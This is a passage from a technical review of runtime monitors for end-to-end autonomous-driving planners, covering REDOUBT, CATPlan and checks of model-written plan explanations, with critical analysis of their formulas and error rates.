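The tests covered four planners: PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope. Each forecasts other road users' movements and plans the ego vehicle's path in one network, but receives tracked objects and a map instead of raw sensor data. The tests therefore leave out the perception errors that a fully end-to-end system can make.

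**Is the scene familiar?** The monitor starts from the features, z, that the planner's encoder produces for each scene. A second network learns a flow, which gradually moves points from a simple known distribution to where the training scenes lie. This technique is called flow matching. To score a new scene, the software runs the flow backwards from z₁, the scene's encoding, to a starting point z₀ and computes

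log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫ ∇ · u(z_t) dt.

Here p₀ is the simple distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, and u is the velocity of the flow. The integral corrects for how much the flow spreads points out. If the flow doubles the distance between neighbouring points along one dimension, the density halves and its logarithm falls by 0.69. A low result means the scene is unlike the training data.

**Is the plan certain?** During training, the software covers the ego vehicle with circles of radius R and measures the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge along the planned path. The penalties are

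collision: max(0, e^(R − d) − 1)

leaving the road: max(0, R − d).

With R = 1.2 metres and d = 0.7 metres, the collision penalty is 0.65 and the road penalty is 0.5. The software adds up the penalties over the circles and averages them over time to get an "energy", then labels the plan risky if the energy exceeds a threshold. A small network learns to predict these labels, so training it requires no recorded crashes.

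Both scores also include the planner's confidence in its candidate paths, E_p = log Σ e^(p_i). The paper calls the p_i probabilities, but they are presumably raw scores, because E_p could vary only between 1.96 and 2.04 if they were six probabilities that sum to 1. The printed formula for collision risk adds this confidence to the risk, so a more confident planner would seem more dangerous. Including the term improved the results, so the software may reverse the sign.

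### Closed-loop results for REDOUBT

Wang, Zhou and colleagues divided nuPlan's 73 scenario types by how common they were. The commoner half, with 95% of the data, counted as familiar, and they trained the planners only on those types. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, the average results for the four planners were as follows:

| Task | AUROC | Best alternative tested | Errors at the 95% setting |
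|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise unfamiliar scenes | 0.82 | 0.76 | Accepts 61% of unfamiliar scenes |
| Predict at-fault collisions | 0.76 | 0.66 | Flags 58% of plans without one |
| Predict leaving the road | 0.79 | 0.67 | Flags 53% of plans that stay on it |

The 95% setting means that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar scenes in the first row, but that it catches 95% of failures in the other two. The first setting raises few false alarms but misses most unfamiliar scenes, while the second flags more than half of the harmless plans, so neither would suit a car that brakes at every alarm.

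The two checks together caught 90.5% of the cases that the researchers defined as potentially unsafe, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. But the researchers counted every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the car drove through it without trouble. They also reported no false-alarm rate for this test, on which a monitor that always raised the alarm would score 100%.

Failures in familiar scenes contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Unfamiliar scenes with driving violations contributed 78.6 points, and those without contributed 10.7. If those labels are right, the planners committed violations in 88% of the unfamiliar scenes that the monitor caught. That seems very high, so the labels may instead describe how uncertain the monitor was.

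REDOUBT adds only 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest using its output as extra information for existing safety systems, which seems right given REDOUBT's error rates.

### Predicting collisions from hidden features

*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor to UniAD and VAD, which both start from camera images. The monitor estimates the chance that the network's plan leads to a collision, using the features from which the network computes its plan and forecasts. It learns to predict the collision penalty, or loss, that engineers already use to train the planner. RiskMonitor also relies on this kind of loss prediction.

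The simplest alternative is to compare the plan with the network's own forecasts and raise an alarm if they come close together. Xiong and colleagues tested this and a small network that used only the planning features. These are the AUROC values:

| Test | Plan compared with forecasts | Planning features only | CATPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dangerous encounters | 0.494 | 0.647 | 0.706 |
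| UniAD on nuScenes | 0.563 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| VAD on nuScenes | 0.612 | 0.788 | 0.922 |

Comparing the plan with the forecasts was little better than guessing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the forecasts put road users in the wrong places or gave unsound probabilities. Another reason may be that a planner that has learned to avoid the movements it expects will mostly collide with road users that move in ways it did not expect, and its own forecasts cannot reveal those collisions.

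For UniAD, adding the features of other road users raised average precision from 27% to 37% but did not raise the AUROC. This partly agrees with Advani and colleagues' finding that simple facts about the ego vehicle and its plan can be quite informative. With VAD, CATPlan caught half of the collisions, and 46% of its alarms were correct. Collisions made up about 6% of that test, far more than on the road, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in a real car.

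The monitor also learned to recognise particular recordings. Its results were almost perfect when training and test data came from the same driving sequence and much worse when they did not. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car. UniAD's features contained no information about the bus, so CATPlan did not predict the collision.

### Comparing the plan with the stated reasons

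Some newer networks write a short explanation of each plan, such as changing lanes because the car ahead is slow. Yu and colleagues tested whether a monitor could use these explanations to check the path. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged them by hand.

A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that the camera images did not support. Explanations that depend on other road users' movements were often unreliable. Only 3 of 8 explanations about giving way were reliable, and 16 of 42 about changing lanes, compared with 40 of 52 about following the car ahead.

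Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Even a monitor that found every mismatch would therefore catch seven of the nine unsafe paths and raise 19 unnecessary alarms. The researchers had also removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which is not possible while the car is driving. Their best automatic monitor, which measured the path relative to the lanes, had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model made the judgement.

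### Does joint training make forecast monitors unnecessary?

The argument for dropping checks on the forecasts is that training corrects forecasts that lead to bad plans and leaves harmless errors alone. Xiong and colleagues point out that an end-to-end planner can also use cues to a driver's intentions that a conventional interface between prediction and planning would discard. An alarm about the network's forecast might then concern something the plan never used. The poor results from comparing plans with forecasts support this argument, as does the earlier evidence that forecast accuracy does not reliably indicate driving quality.

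But training can correct only the mistakes that occur in training. Two of the imitation planners in the CARNOVEL tests scored almost perfectly on CARLA's standard benchmark, yet they completed only 8% and 20% of the roundabout runs. Despite joint training, UniAD still planned to drive straight on when a car it had detected was approaching from the side. Because the forecast and the plan draw on the same features, one perception error can make both wrong, as happened with the undetected bus.

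The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the network's own forecasts are a poor standard for judging its plan beforehand. They are still useful once other road users have moved. If the network forecast that a van would wait and the van pulls out, the network has misjudged the scene, and its next plan deserves less trust. None of these studies directly tested whether a forecast monitor helps, which would require running the same network in closed loop with and without one and counting the collisions.

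A carmaker can also check the plan against forecasts from a second predictor with its own perception. The planning-cost detector would then have forecasts to use again, and the second system might have detected the bus. But running a second system takes more computing power, and if engineers train both systems on the same recordings, both may fail in the same unfamiliar scene.
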